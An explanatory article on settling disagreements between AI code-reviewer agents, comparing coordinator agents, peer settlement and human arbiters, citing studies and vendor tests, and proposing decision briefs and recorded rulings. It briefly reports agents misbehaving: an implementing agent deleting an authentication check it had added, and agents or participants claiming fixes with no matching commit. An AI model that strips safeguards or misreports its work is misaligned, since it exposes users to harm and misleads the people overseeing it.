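# Human or automated arbitration when AI code reviewers disagree

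## How reviewer disagreements arise and who can settle them

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared codebase. For decades, both the author and the reviewer were people. In an agentic pipeline, AI agents write, review or merge code with little step-by-step human direction. Agents serve as both authors and reviewers, and several may review the same change. Their advice can conflict, as when one reviewer asks for a safeguard that another considers unnecessary, or when two find the same bug but want incompatible fixes. The pipeline then needs an arbiter with the power to make the final decision. The arbiter can be a person, an agent or a group of agents.

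AI review of AI-written code was almost absent from public projects at the start of 2025. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched activity on the code-hosting site GitHub from January 2024 to April 2026 for signatures left by AI products and identified 2.83 million pull requests by AI agents. (A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review; GitLab calls it a merge request, and Meta calls it a diff.) At least one AI reviewer had looked at 8.8% of these pull requests, and the number reviewed by AI each quarter rose from fewer than 100 in early 2025 to roughly 80,000 by that year's third quarter. The counts are lower bounds because many agents leave no signature. People may also have reviewed some of the same changes. The study measures how many comments the AI reviewers made and how soon they began, but not how conflicts between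 reviewers ended, and data on that are much harder to find.

### From specification to merge

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual route for a code change. A product manager or team lead opens an issue that defines the work, and a developer writes the code on a separate branch and submits it as a pull request. Reviewers then approve it, reject it or ask for revisions. If they ask for revisions, the developer pushes new commits and the reviewers look again. Once approved, the change can be merged into the main codebase.

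An agentic pipeline follows this route but uses agents in place of most of the people. *Too Many Cooks*, a blog post by Shane Schisler, an engineer at the software security vendor Contrast Security, describes a small test pipeline with a common design. An implementing agent drafted code from a feature specification. A panel of reviewer agents then read the draft, each responsible for one area: security, access control, architecture, code quality, or product fit, meaning whether the code did what the specification asked and nothing more. The implementing agent revised the code based on their combined comments, and the cycle repeated for a fixed number of rounds.

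*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs up to seven specialist AI reviewers on a change, each with deliberately narrow instructions. The security reviewer is told to report problems such as injection flaws and hardcoded passwords, and to leave out others, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely preconditions. Cloudflare's engineers consider the list of exclusions more valuable than the list of what to report, because without it the reviewers produce speculative warnings that developers soon learn to ignore.

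A finding is a problem that a reviewer reports, usually with a severity label. Cloudflare uses three labels: critical for problems that will cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit, warning for measurable regressions or concrete risks, and suggestion for improvements worth considering. A reviewer may also give a verdict, its overall decision on the change. The reviewer prompt in *Adversarial Review* (2026), a study of structured disagreement between reviewing agents, requires one of two closing lines: APPROVE, or NEEDS_CHANGES with a one-line summary of the top issue.

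### How two correct reviewers can conflict

Suppose a shop wants a page where customers can reset a forgotten password, and the specification says the page should tell visitors when the address they enter has no account. The implementing agent builds this. The security reviewer, which must report anything that leaks private information, raises a high-severity objection because a stranger could enter thousands of addresses and learn which ones belong to customers. The product-fit reviewer, which must report departures from the specification, finds none and approves.

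The implementing agent then rewrites the page so that every visitor gets the same neutral message. The security reviewer approves the change, but the product-fit reviewer reports that a required message has disappeared and also rates the problem as high severity.

Neither reviewer has made a mistake, and reading the code more closely would not help. The pipeline lacks a ranking of the shop's two goals, sparing forgetful customers some confusion and keeping its customer list private. The severity labels cannot provide that ranking, because each reviewer grades on the scale of its own brief. Schisler describes it as a common design error in such pipelines to assume that a "high" from a product reviewer and a "high" from a security reviewer measure the same thing. Even if both reviewers agreed that the leak had to be fixed, one might recommend the neutral message and the other a limit on how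 many addresses a visitor can try.

### Who makes the final call

Approving a change and settling a dispute about it are separate powers. A team can let agents approve routine changes but send every dispute to a person, or it can let agents settle their disputes and then require a person to approve every change. Most accounts of working pipelines are about approval, so a reader can learn that a company's agents merge code on their own without learning how disputes between them are settled.

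In the most familiar arrangement, a person decides. GitLab's *Security Review Agent*, a page of product documentation, describes an agent that posts its findings on a merge request. The user either applies the suggested fix or closes the thread after judging the finding to be a false positive or an accepted risk. The user can therefore overrule a finding that is true by accepting the risk. GitLab describes this for a single agent's findings. When two agents conflict, the person makes the same judgment with both findings in view, and on the password page could ask the shop's owner what they prefer.

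A team can instead give the decision to a coordinator agent, which reads the other reviewers' findings and issues the single binding verdict. Cloudflare's coordinator runs on a stronger model than the reviewers do. It merges duplicate findings, moves misfiled ones to the right category, and drops those that it judges speculative or false, opening the source code when it is unsure. A fixed rubric then turns what remains into a verdict:

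| What remains after filtering | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or trivial suggestions | Approve |
| Suggestions only, or some warnings without risk to production | Approve with comments |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval by the agent |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Block the merge |

A human reviewer can override all of this by commenting "break glass", which forces an approval.

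A PM agent is a coordinator agent acting as product or project manager, and it judges disputes against the specification and the delivery goal. The choice of standard can decide a dispute in advance. On the password page, a PM agent would have good reason to side with the product-fit reviewer, because the specification explicitly asks for the message. Under Cloudflare's rubric, the outcome would depend on whether the coordinator rated the leak as critical.

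In peer settlement, the reviewer agents vote, debate or criticise each other's reviews until they agree on a verdict, with no higher authority involved. In *Adversarial Review*, a critic agent reads the reviewer's report, judges whether each reported issue is a real bug, names any real bugs the reviewer missed, and ends with AGREE or DISAGREE.

In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a looser way for agents to settle disagreements among themselves at OpenAI, where the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line of an internal product. Codex requests reviews from other agents, responds to their comments and revises the code until all the agent reviewers are satisfied. People may review the change but don't have to. Codex turns to a person only "when judgment is required". This is a form of escalation, in which agents pass a dispute to a person, but Lopopolo doesn't explain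 how to tell when judgment is required.

When every reviewer must be satisfied, each one has a veto. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalled that the authoring agent was at first willing to be "bullied" by the reviewing agent, and that changes could then go back and forth without converging. His team told the reviewer to lean toward merging and let the author defer comments or push back on them. This weakened the reviewer's veto, but it also gave the authoring agent some of the power to settle disagreements about its own work.

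Some pipelines assign no one to settle disagreements. The software pastes every finding into one revision prompt at equal weight, so the implementing agent becomes the arbiter by default, with no instructions for resolving conflicts. Schisler points out that security findings usually call for more code and product findings for less, so deleting code is often the easiest way to address the most findings. In one of his tests, the implementing agent deleted an authentication check it had added a round earlier.

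Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a second test, in which the reviewers disagreed about how to fix a bug. The specification required users to confirm a change of email address through a message sent to the old address. The implementing agent built the confirmation step but left open an older route that skipped it. Every reviewer that raised the bypass treated it as a real problem, but one recommended rejecting such requests, another removing the address from them, and a third ignoring the address. The implementing agent first tried rejecting the requests, which broke other parts of the program that relied on them. The loop reached its round limit after three rounds and about half an hour, with the bypass still there and 37 findings remaining, seven of them blocking.

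These are two runs by a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject. They show that a pipeline without an arbiter can fail this way, but Schisler reports that most of his wider set of runs converged cleanly.

### From inspection meetings to agent teams

Human reviewers disagreed too, and over fifty years software teams developed a fairly stable way to settle their disagreements. Formal review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan published an inspection method he had developed at IBM. Kamalı and colleagues summarise it as five steps (overview, preparation, inspection meeting, rework and follow-up) with fixed roles, including a moderator who led the process. No work passed until the team had verified all the rework against written checklists. Fagan reported that inspections could catch most errors before testing, in some cases up to 80%.

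Review meetings were slow, and in the 1990s a study by Lawrence Votta found that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone. Open-source projects meanwhile reviewed code by email. Anyone could comment on a patch, and the author revised it until the maintainer, the person responsible for that part of the project, judged it ready. GitHub, launched in 2008, made the pull request the standard form of this practice. Automated tests took over routine checks, but project owners kept the final decision, so it was clear who would settle a dispute between two human reviewers.

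The first agent teams for code review were modeled on a company hierarchy rather than on the role of a maintainer. *CodeAgent* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) assigned language models the roles of chief executive, chief product officer, chief technology officer, coder and reviewer, and had them converse in pairs through four phases. At the end, all five combined their opinions into a final comment. A supervising agent, the QA-Checker, monitored each conversation and, if an answer strayed from the question, added instructions and asked again.

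Tang and colleagues tested CodeAgent with and without its supervisor, the QA-Checker, on 3,545 code changes. People confirmed 449 of the 483 vulnerabilities it reported with the QA-Checker, and 413 of 564 without it. Supervision therefore reduced false alarms and increased the number of confirmed vulnerabilities. But the QA-Checker kept conversations on topic and did not settle disagreements between reviewers, and the models are now long out of date, so CodeAgent is more a precursor of the coordinator agent than evidence for one.

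Researchers disagree about how much of the maintainer's role should remain. Kamalı and colleagues propose a workflow in which agents gather evidence and draft comments, while human reviewers still approve the change or request revisions. Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agent sign-off suffices for most changes. In his view, people who review agent-written code tend to approve whatever looks plausible, so their approval delays the work without giving real assurance. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. Both papers base their arguments on existing literature, and neither tests its proposal.

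### Time, cost and wrong decisions

Three measures make the arrangements comparable. Time to a decision runs from when two findings or verdicts conflict until a binding verdict exists. It is easy to confuse with the time to the first comment, which shows only how soon a dispute can start. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the median time from the opening of a pull request to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when author and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product, though only about a third of the same-product pairs had usable timestamps. Cost of a decision is the price of the model calls plus the paid time of anyone who takes part.

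The rate of wrong decisions combines two kinds of error. An arbiter can let a defect through, or it can block or damage a good change, for instance by upholding a false finding and so forcing the author to remove correct code. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. In a post on its alignment blog about training a code reviewer, OpenAI reports that it accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real defects that the reviewer reports) in exchange for higher precision (the share of reported defects that are real), because people bypass a noisy reviewer. Cloudflare's rubric leans the same way, approving an otherwise clean change that has a single warning.

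A combined error rate can hide how many defects an arbiter lets through. Suppose 100 disputed changes reach an arbiter, and 90 are sound and 10 are defective. An arbiter that approves everything makes ten wrong decisions. A second arbiter blocks eight of the defective changes but also ten of the sound ones, so it makes twelve wrong decisions. The first arbiter has the lower combined error rate even though it catches no defects. An evaluation therefore needs to report missed defects as a share of defective changes and, separately, wrongly blocked changes as a share of sound ones.

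Which error does more harm depends on how easily a team can undo a merge. Lopopolo's team merges changes with few blocking checks because, at its volume, correcting mistakes is easy and waiting causes long delays. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project where agents produced code more slowly. The team's product was also an internal beta with hundreds of users, and a follow-up pull request cannot undo some errors, such as leaking a customer list.

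## Sorting a disagreement before anyone rules on it

Many disagreements between reviewers don't need an arbiter. Some disappear when the pipeline merges findings that describe the same bug, and others end when someone runs the code. The procedure has four steps: merge duplicates, work out what each dispute is about, settle the factual ones with evidence, and send only the rest to an arbiter. *AI Code Review Needs Dissent, Not Consensus* (Crosley, 2026) recommends a similar sequence based on practice. It offers no measurements, but there is evidence for several of the steps.

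### Merging duplicates and identifying the dispute

Merging duplicate reports comes first because they make a problem look larger and more contentious than it is. In Contrast Security's email-confirmation run, by the second round four reviewers were reporting the same bypass, and the implementing agent received their reports as separate items. A merged record would have shown one problem with three proposed fixes.

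Cloudflare leaves this job to its coordinator, but software can do it earlier if reviewers report in a fixed format. *The Star Chamber*, a 2026 blog post from the AI company Mozilla.ai, describes a review tool in which each model returns a location, a category, a severity, a description and a suggested fix. The tool then groups findings by location and category. This can wrongly combine two bugs on the same line, or separate reports of one bug that reviewers found in different files. The merged record should keep each reviewer's evidence and proposed fix so that someone can split it again.

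The next step is to ask what the reviewers would still disagree about if both could watch the code run on every relevant input. A dispute about facts would be settled. In a dispute about severity, both reviewers would agree that the behaviour is wrong but still disagree on whether to hold the merge. In a dispute about requirements, they would agree on what the code does but disagree on whether the product should do it.

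| Dispute | Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Is this a bug? | A test, a reproduction or a cited line |
| Severity | Does it block the merge? | A shared scale, then a decision about acceptable risk |
| Requirements | Should the product do this at all? | The specification, a standing policy or the product's owner |

A disagreement about how to fix a bug usually breaks down into these parts. In the email run, tests could have ruled out the proposal to reject requests that contained a new address, because it broke programs that sent back the whole user record. The other two proposals were to remove the address and to ignore it. As Contrast Security describes them, the caller gets the same result from both, a successful request and an unchanged address, so much of that dispute was about wording.

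### Settling facts and regrading severity

Reviewers that only read code can agree on a bug that does not exist. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and other software. Ten AI agents, including a senior arbiter, unanimously confirmed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They believed that an attacker could decrypt a message by sending altered copies and watching for differences in the program's response. A separate agent with a fresh context compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would have had no difference to observe. Only this test exposed the agents' mistake. All ten had assumed that a correctly padded message must yield the real key, which is true of the original message but not of the altered copies.

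Tests can mislead too. One of Agarwal's tests appeared to confirm a leak in a library but had detected its own computation. *AnyPoC* (2026) presents a system for writing and checking proof-of-concept tests, short programs meant to trigger a reported bug. The agent that writes such a test may invent the results of running it or rely on settings that no real user would choose. A checking agent therefore states in advance what signal the bug should produce, reruns the test, and looks for that signal in the new trace. Any pipeline can do the same. A sound reproduction proves that the bug exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attempt was poor, so the pipeline should treat the two outcomes differently.

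A cited line can settle whether the code contains something if someone traces the code behind it far enough. In Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, a scanner reported a critical flaw at a line that inserted text into a database query. The report was false because the text was a constant written into the program, so no attacker could change it. An instruction to prefer the side with concrete evidence, such as the one in a prompt from *Adversarial Review*, still depends on this check.

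Asking a reviewer to explain itself is a poor substitute for running the code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions when it answered only yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain its answer and propose a fix. It accepted fewer buggy solutions when it had to explain and fix, but it had accepted only 2.4% of them when answering yes or no. Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Newer models may do better, and the tasks were much smaller than a typical pull request, but the pattern still matters because review pipelines routinely ask for an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen propose using the fix as evidence by running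 the original and revised code against the same tests.

Commercial tools already include checks of this kind. Anthropic's Code Review compares candidate findings with the code's actual behaviour, then merges duplicates and ranks what remains. OpenAI's *Codex Security* documentation describes a security agent that validates likely vulnerabilities in an isolated environment before showing them to the user. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, false positives fell by more than half during the product's beta, but the company does not say how much of the improvement came from validation. Both products use these checks to filter findings and do not claim to settle disputes, though the same checks can also do that. To limit the work involved, Crosley suggests starting with quick questions, such as whether the file exists and whether the changed code is reachable, and saving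 full reproductions for high-impact claims.

Severity labels need regrading before anyone compares them. When Contrast Security scanned the same code repeatedly, one scanner downgraded two findings from critical to high between runs. In Agarwal's project, agents told to challenge severity scores lowered eight of the nine they examined. Much of a severity dispute is factual: whether outside input can reach the code, what an attacker would need, and what would happen after an attack. Once the pipeline has answered those questions, the arbiter only has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for an earlier release.

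### When the specification is silent

Suppose a specification calls for an endpoint (an address through which other programs can use the software) that deletes records, but leaves out who may call it. A version that requires an administrator's login and a version open to the whole network both fit the specification, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

Agents can still reason about which version the author probably wanted, and requiring a login is usually the right guess. But that guess is based on common practice, and this product may be an exception. For example, the company might already check logins at a gateway in front of the service. The agents can't learn about the gateway or the author's wishes through more discussion, so someone outside it has to provide that information.

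A written policy can settle in advance what a specification leaves open. If the company requires an administrator's login on every endpoint that changes production data, the reviewers only have to resolve the factual question of whether this endpoint does so.

Agents seldom seek missing information unprompted. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in versions with something ambiguous or missing. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of runs and respected the task's restrictions in 98.7%. When the instructions omitted the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of runs but respected the restrictions in only 4.7%. The test itself partly explains that fall, since an agent cannot reliably obey a rule it has not seen. The agents' failure to ask questions is better evidence. Huang and colleagues estimate that giving complete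 information to every agent that asked a question would have raised compliance only to 9.4%. The benchmark tested single agents carrying out tasks, so it is indirect evidence about reviewers and applies more closely to an implementing agent that revises code against an incomplete specification.

Difficult cases often have gaps in the written requirements. *Asking What Matters* (2026) classifies what was missing from 112 underspecified issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems. Error details were missing from 65% of them, and an agent can often recover those by running the code. The expected behaviour was missing from 33%, and an agent cannot learn that by running the code.

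### How an authentication check disappeared

Contrast Security's August 2026 account of the deleted authentication check follows one such dispute through a pipeline. The specification described an administrative endpoint for deleting database records but included no authentication requirement. The first draft worked, but it didn't check the caller's identity or role. The review panel objected, and the implementing agent added a check of the caller's login token, an administrator field on the user record and a role check inside the endpoint.

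Five of the six reviewers then raised no further objections, but the product reviewer reported the authentication as high-severity scope creep, meaning work that nobody had requested. The pipeline passed this objection on at the same severity as security findings. In the last round of edits, the implementing agent removed the authentication, leaving an endpoint that anyone on the network could use to delete records.

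Sorting the disagreement would have shown at the second review that it was a requirements dispute. The reviewers agreed on what the code did, so a test would not have helped. They disagreed about who should be allowed to delete records, a question the product's owner could have answered.

Contrast Security blames the tendency of security findings to add code and product findings to remove it. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one instance observed by a security vendor, and Contrast does not say how often the same specification led to the same result. Its email run is evidence against the explanation, because the security fix removed a capability from an old route. Product reviewers also ask for more code whenever a required feature is missing.

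A simpler explanation also fits the account. If the security reviewers were among the five satisfied reviewers, their original demand may no longer have been on the list when the agent made its last edits. Nothing on the list would then have conflicted with the product reviewer's objection, and the agent might have followed it whether it called for more code or less. A team could test the two explanations by running the same specification many times and keeping resolved findings on the list in half of the runs. It could also reverse the roles, with the security reviewer asking for a deletion and the product reviewer for an addition. If the asymmetry is real, the agent should still tend to choose deletion.

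### Weighing the remedies

Contrast Security's first remedy is a fixed precedence rule that bars product and feature reviewers from causing an agent to remove a security control. The rule would have kept the authentication in place, but it causes problems when the security reviewer is wrong. Suppose that reviewer demands a login on a status page that monitoring software must read without one. The rule overrides the product reviewer's correct objection, and the monitoring stops working. In its broadest form, the rule also lets a security reviewer overturn an explicit decision, such as the shop's choice to tell visitors that an address has no account.

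Contrast's figures suggest that such mistakes could be frequent. In the scanner study, three models voted on 523 findings from an AI scan, and Contrast's engineers judged half of the findings that remained after the vote to be false positives. The company sells a competing approach, and it tested the scanners on long-established code, where earlier tools had already found the easy problems, so the share could be lower for new code. Still, a rule that protects every security finding also protects the false ones, so a pipeline should check the facts before applying precedence.

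The downside also depends on how a team implements the rule. Ranking security findings above all others of equal severity favours security in every dispute. Contrast Security also suggests a separate auditor that acts only when an agent removes an existing security control. This rule is much narrower, because reviewers can still challenge new security demands. If the auditor refers deletions to a person instead of forbidding them, a mistaken control can still be removed. However, the auditor must compare each revision with the one before it. In the deletion case, the first draft and the final version both lacked authentication, so comparing only those two would have shown no loss.

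The second remedy is to involve a person when reviewers have not agreed after two or three rounds. Contrast Security's account of the email run gives a more exact trigger, which is to stop if the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. This rule would have stopped the email run, which had one blocking finding at the first review, seven in the second round and still seven at the end. Duplicates should be removed before counting, or the count will partly measure how many reviewers noticed the same bug.

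The same trigger could easily have missed the deleted authentication, because most of the panel was satisfied until the last edit brought back a problem the agent had already solved. Catching such a regression requires a review after the final edit and an alert when a closed finding reopens. Waiting for a third round does not help settle a requirements dispute, so the pipeline can send it to an arbiter as soon as sorting identifies it.

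Contrast Security's third remedy is to review the specification before anyone writes code. The company gave six specifications to a panel of four reviewers covering trust, access control, architecture and data handling. Four of the specifications contained deliberate flaws, and the panel flagged them all. It also reported problems in the other two, which Contrast had written to be secure, as controls. One of these specified how to sign login tokens but did not require the software that checks tokens to accept only that method, which can let an attacker forge a token. Contrast accepts that the panel was right.

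All six specifications therefore drew findings, so the test cannot show whether the panel would pass a sound one. A panel that objected to everything would have achieved the same result on the four flawed specifications. A stronger argument for reviewing specifications before implementation is that the owner can answer a question such as "who may call this endpoint?" before two agents have built and removed the same feature.

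### Keeping a lone finding visible

Sorting can also lose findings. A pipeline that treats agreement as confirmation may discard a problem reported by only one reviewer before anyone tests it. Mozilla.ai's tool avoids this by keeping every finding and labeling it by level of agreement. *The Star Chamber* explains that the tool sends the same code to several models, by default Claude, GPT and Gemini, which review it independently. The tool labels a finding "consensus" if every model reported it, "majority" if at least two did, and "individual" if only one did. The output is advisory, and the developer decides what to do with it.

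The post's author finds that issues the models agree on are almost always worth fixing, but that an observation from only one model is sometimes the most valuable feedback. These are impressions from using the tool, not measurements. In the post's example, a review of the tool's own code, the three unanimous findings listed were all of medium severity. The only high-severity finding listed, that the tool could load malicious packages, came from two of the three models.

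An agreement count shows how many models reported a problem, but a model can fail to report a real one for many reasons. When Contrast Security ran one scanner three times on the same code, only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings appeared in every run. A model that doesn't report a bug may therefore simply have missed it on that run. In a panel of specialists, only one reviewer may report a security flaw because the others were told to look for other things. In a separate comparison of three scanners, all three agreed on just 3 of 59 findings, and the two clearest real vulnerabilities were not among them. Models can also agree because they share a mistake, as the ten agents did in the OpenSSL case.

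Models can also be unanimously wrong when they reject a finding. Agarwal's agents dismissed an overflow bug in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require 174 MB of data, more than an attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them, and an agent assigned to argue for the bug found a 4.8 KB trigger. The bug is now in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-41254. Agarwal worked alone and without a controlled comparison, so these cases show that unanimous agents can be wrong, but not how often they are.

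Crosley would keep a minority finding open until evidence disproves it. His pipeline gives each finding a state, such as confirmed, disproven, awaiting human judgement or report-only, and records the evidence behind it, so if the same false alarm returns, the team can see why it was disproven the first time. Investigating every lone finding would take a lot of work, though. In Contrast Security's comparison, 42 of the 59 findings came from a single scanner. A pipeline can test the severe ones first and leave the others visible as report-only, without holding up the merge. If an arbiter overrules an untested finding, the pipeline should record it as overruled, not disproven, so that the team knows where to look if the bug appears later.

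## Giving the final call to a person

Once a pipeline has merged duplicate findings and tested the factual claims, the remaining disputes are mostly about what the product should do and how much risk is acceptable. A person may know things the agents don't, such as what the product's owner wants or what the company has promised a customer. But a person who approves without studying the dispute delays the decision without improving it.

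### Choosing the person

The arbiter needs authority over the question and enough knowledge of the product to understand the consequences. On the password page, the shop's owner can decide whether sparing customers some confusion is worth revealing who has an account. An engineer can explain how easily a stranger could exploit the message, but how much customer privacy to give up isn't an engineering question. If nobody has both authority and knowledge, the person with authority should decide after an engineer has checked the facts.

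Many organisations have not agreed who holds that authority. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. When asked who is accountable for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% of respondents named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. Organisations should therefore name an arbiter and a substitute for each pipeline before the first dispute.

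The requester is a natural choice to settle disputes about requirements, because they know what they wanted. They are a worse choice for disputes about risk, because they benefit from an early release while other people may suffer the harm.

### Writing the decision brief

A decision brief is a short document that gives the arbiter everything needed to rule. It states the question in one sentence, then sets out the two positions, the code each one cites, the test results and the consequence of each choice. Here is a brief for the password page, with invented test results:

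| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the reset page tell visitors that an address has no account? |
| Case for the message | The specification asks for it. Without it, customers who mistype their address wait for an email that never comes. Cites the specification and the line that displays the message. |
| Case against | A stranger can use it to find out who is a customer. Cites the same line and the lack of any limit on attempts. |
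| Test results | A script tried 1,000 addresses in two minutes and identified every customer among them. The sign-up page does not reveal the same information. |
| If the message stays | Someone could compile a customer list, and the shop could not undo the leak. |
| If the message goes | Some customers will be confused and may contact support. The shop can restore the message at any time. |
| Unknown | How often customers mistype their address, and whether a limit on attempts would stop a patient attacker. |

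The result about the sign-up page could change the ruling. If strangers could already use that page to find out which addresses had accounts, removing the message from the reset page would protect very little. The arbiter can also ask for another test or choose an option neither side proposed, such as keeping the message and limiting attempts.

Each reviewer should write its own side of the brief, and software should combine the parts. If a coordinator agent writes the whole document, its selection of facts can amount to a recommendation. Kamalı and colleagues propose a workflow with useful rules for any agent that summarises the others' work. Every claim comes with a file path, line number or measurement, weakly supported claims are marked, and contradictions between agents are shown instead of quietly resolved. The brief should also leave out how many agents support each side. Ten agents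 supported the false report of an OpenSSL flaw, and an arbiter who knew the count might not have investigated further.

The reviewers' original comments are a poor substitute for a brief. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by people and AI agents in 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 open-source projects. On human-written code, 87.7% of the agents' comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of people's comments. The agents' comments were also harder to read, averaging 43 to 44 on a 100-point readability scale, compared with 67 to 73 for people's. An arbiter who receives two such comments must work out from the proposed fixes what the reviewers disagree about.

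If an agent has recommended a ruling, the brief should hide the recommendation at first. The arbiter reads the two cases, writes a provisional answer with a one-sentence reason, and only then opens the recommendation. If it changes the arbiter's mind, the arbiter notes which fact or argument did so. A decisive fact that appears only in the recommendation should have been in the brief, and the side it counts against should have a chance to answer it.

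### Recording the ruling

If a ruling exists only in a comment thread, the same dispute can return, because a reviewer agent usually starts each review with no memory of earlier ones. If the shop's owner chooses the neutral message but the specification still asks for the old one, the product-fit reviewer will correctly report a missing requirement the next time that page changes.

The ruling therefore has to go into the text the reviewers read. For a requirements dispute, that means amending the specification, and for a decision that applies more widely, adding a policy to the reviewers' instructions. The entry should give the ruling, the reason, the person who made it, the code it covers and the facts it depended on. Apart from the name, an entry might read: "The reset page shows every visitor the same message, because a script could otherwise identify customers. This applies to all pages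 that accept an email address without a login. Reconsider this if the sign-up page starts to reveal which addresses have accounts."

The last sentence gives later reviewers a legitimate way to reopen the question if the facts change. Without it, an old ruling could suppress a valid objection. When a reviewer raises a settled issue, the software can attach the ruling to the finding and ask whether any of the listed facts have changed. If none have, the finding doesn't need to go back to the arbiter.

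Someone or something also has to check that the final code follows the ruling. Zhong and colleagues quote a conversation in which a person asked an agent to move part of a change into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then admitted it couldn't, and the exchange ran to 16 turns. The researchers also examined 383 suggestions by AI reviewers that never made it into the code. In 11.2% of them, a participant claimed to have fixed the issue but the researchers found no matching commit. A test written from the ruling is a better check than the implementing agent's report. For the password page, that test would submit a registered and an unregistered address and compare the responses.

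### How people review agents' work

Researchers have studied how people review agents' code much more than how people settle disputes between agents. Their findings about approval still show how much attention and knowledge a human arbiter is likely to bring.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, almost 23% were reviewed only by agents, and 15.9% had a person visibly take part in the review. The true share reviewed by a person is probably higher, because the data don't show whether a maintainer read the code before merging it without comment.

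Within the same projects, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those by human authors, which suggests that the figures above do not reflect neglect of agents' code in particular. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Many of the other comments evaluated the code, but Duma and colleagues put brief approvals such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much checking took place. The comparison also does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

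When a person does get involved, it is usually just one. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou at the Rochester Institute of Technology sorted 25,264 agent pull requests from May to July 2025 by who had reviewed them and who had committed code to them. A single developer handled 78.9%, reading the agent's code, making any corrections and merging it. Duma and colleagues found lower participation, probably largely because they counted only recorded reviews, while the Rochester researchers also counted people who committed code.

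Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. These similar rates don't show that a second person adds nothing, because the groups did different work and the data do not cover reverts or later bugs. New features were the most common work in the solo cases, and fixes were the most common in the shared ones. It matters more for arbitration that the developer who directed the agent may be the only person who knows the disputed code, and may also be the one who most wants it merged.

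In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. That is more review than the GitHub studies suggest, but both can be right, because the survey asked people in organisations while the GitHub studies measured traces left in public projects. The survey is less reassuring about how well people review. Of the respondents, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code without understanding every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge a change's effect on the architecture and how far the damage would spread if it failed. CodeRabbit benefits if buyers believe that human reviewers are overstretched, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. They still support including a change's consequences in the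 brief, because many arbiters couldn't work those out from the code alone.

Zhong and colleagues found that people exchanged 11.8% more comments per conversation when reviewing agent-written code, a small increase from 1.76 comments to roughly two. In the same study, developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people. In a sample of 383 unadopted AI suggestions, the suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of cases and unnecessary in 16.4%. In another 24.0%, someone fixed the problem a different way. An arbiter should therefore decide whether there is a problem before deciding how to fix it, or a bad fix may discredit a valid objection.

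Developers adopted 75.8% of the suggestions from people that passed on knowledge of the project, such as its conventions or the new name of a class. This was the highest rate for any kind of suggestion from people, and AI reviewers rarely made such suggestions. This is some evidence that people contribute most when the answer lies outside the code under review. But adoption is an imperfect measure of quality, because developers may find it harder to ignore a colleague than a bot.

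### Adding a reviewer to the riskiest changes

A randomised experiment at Meta provides stronger evidence about what an additional person changes. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues used a model to score each diff's risk of causing a production incident. They took the riskiest 5%, 15,794 diffs over five weeks, and randomly assigned about half to the usual review process. For the rest, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge a diff that was still high-risk without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason.

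| Measure | Change relative to usual review |
|---|---|
| Reviewer comments | +6.18% |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | +9% |
| Versions published by the author | +4.89% |
| Diffs abandoned by the author | +13.09% |
| Diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Reviewers' active time | +0.97% |
| Time from publication to merge | +0.45% |

Reviews became somewhat deeper and took very little extra time. The number of rejections did not change significantly, so the added reviewers seem to have influenced authors more through comments than through rejections.

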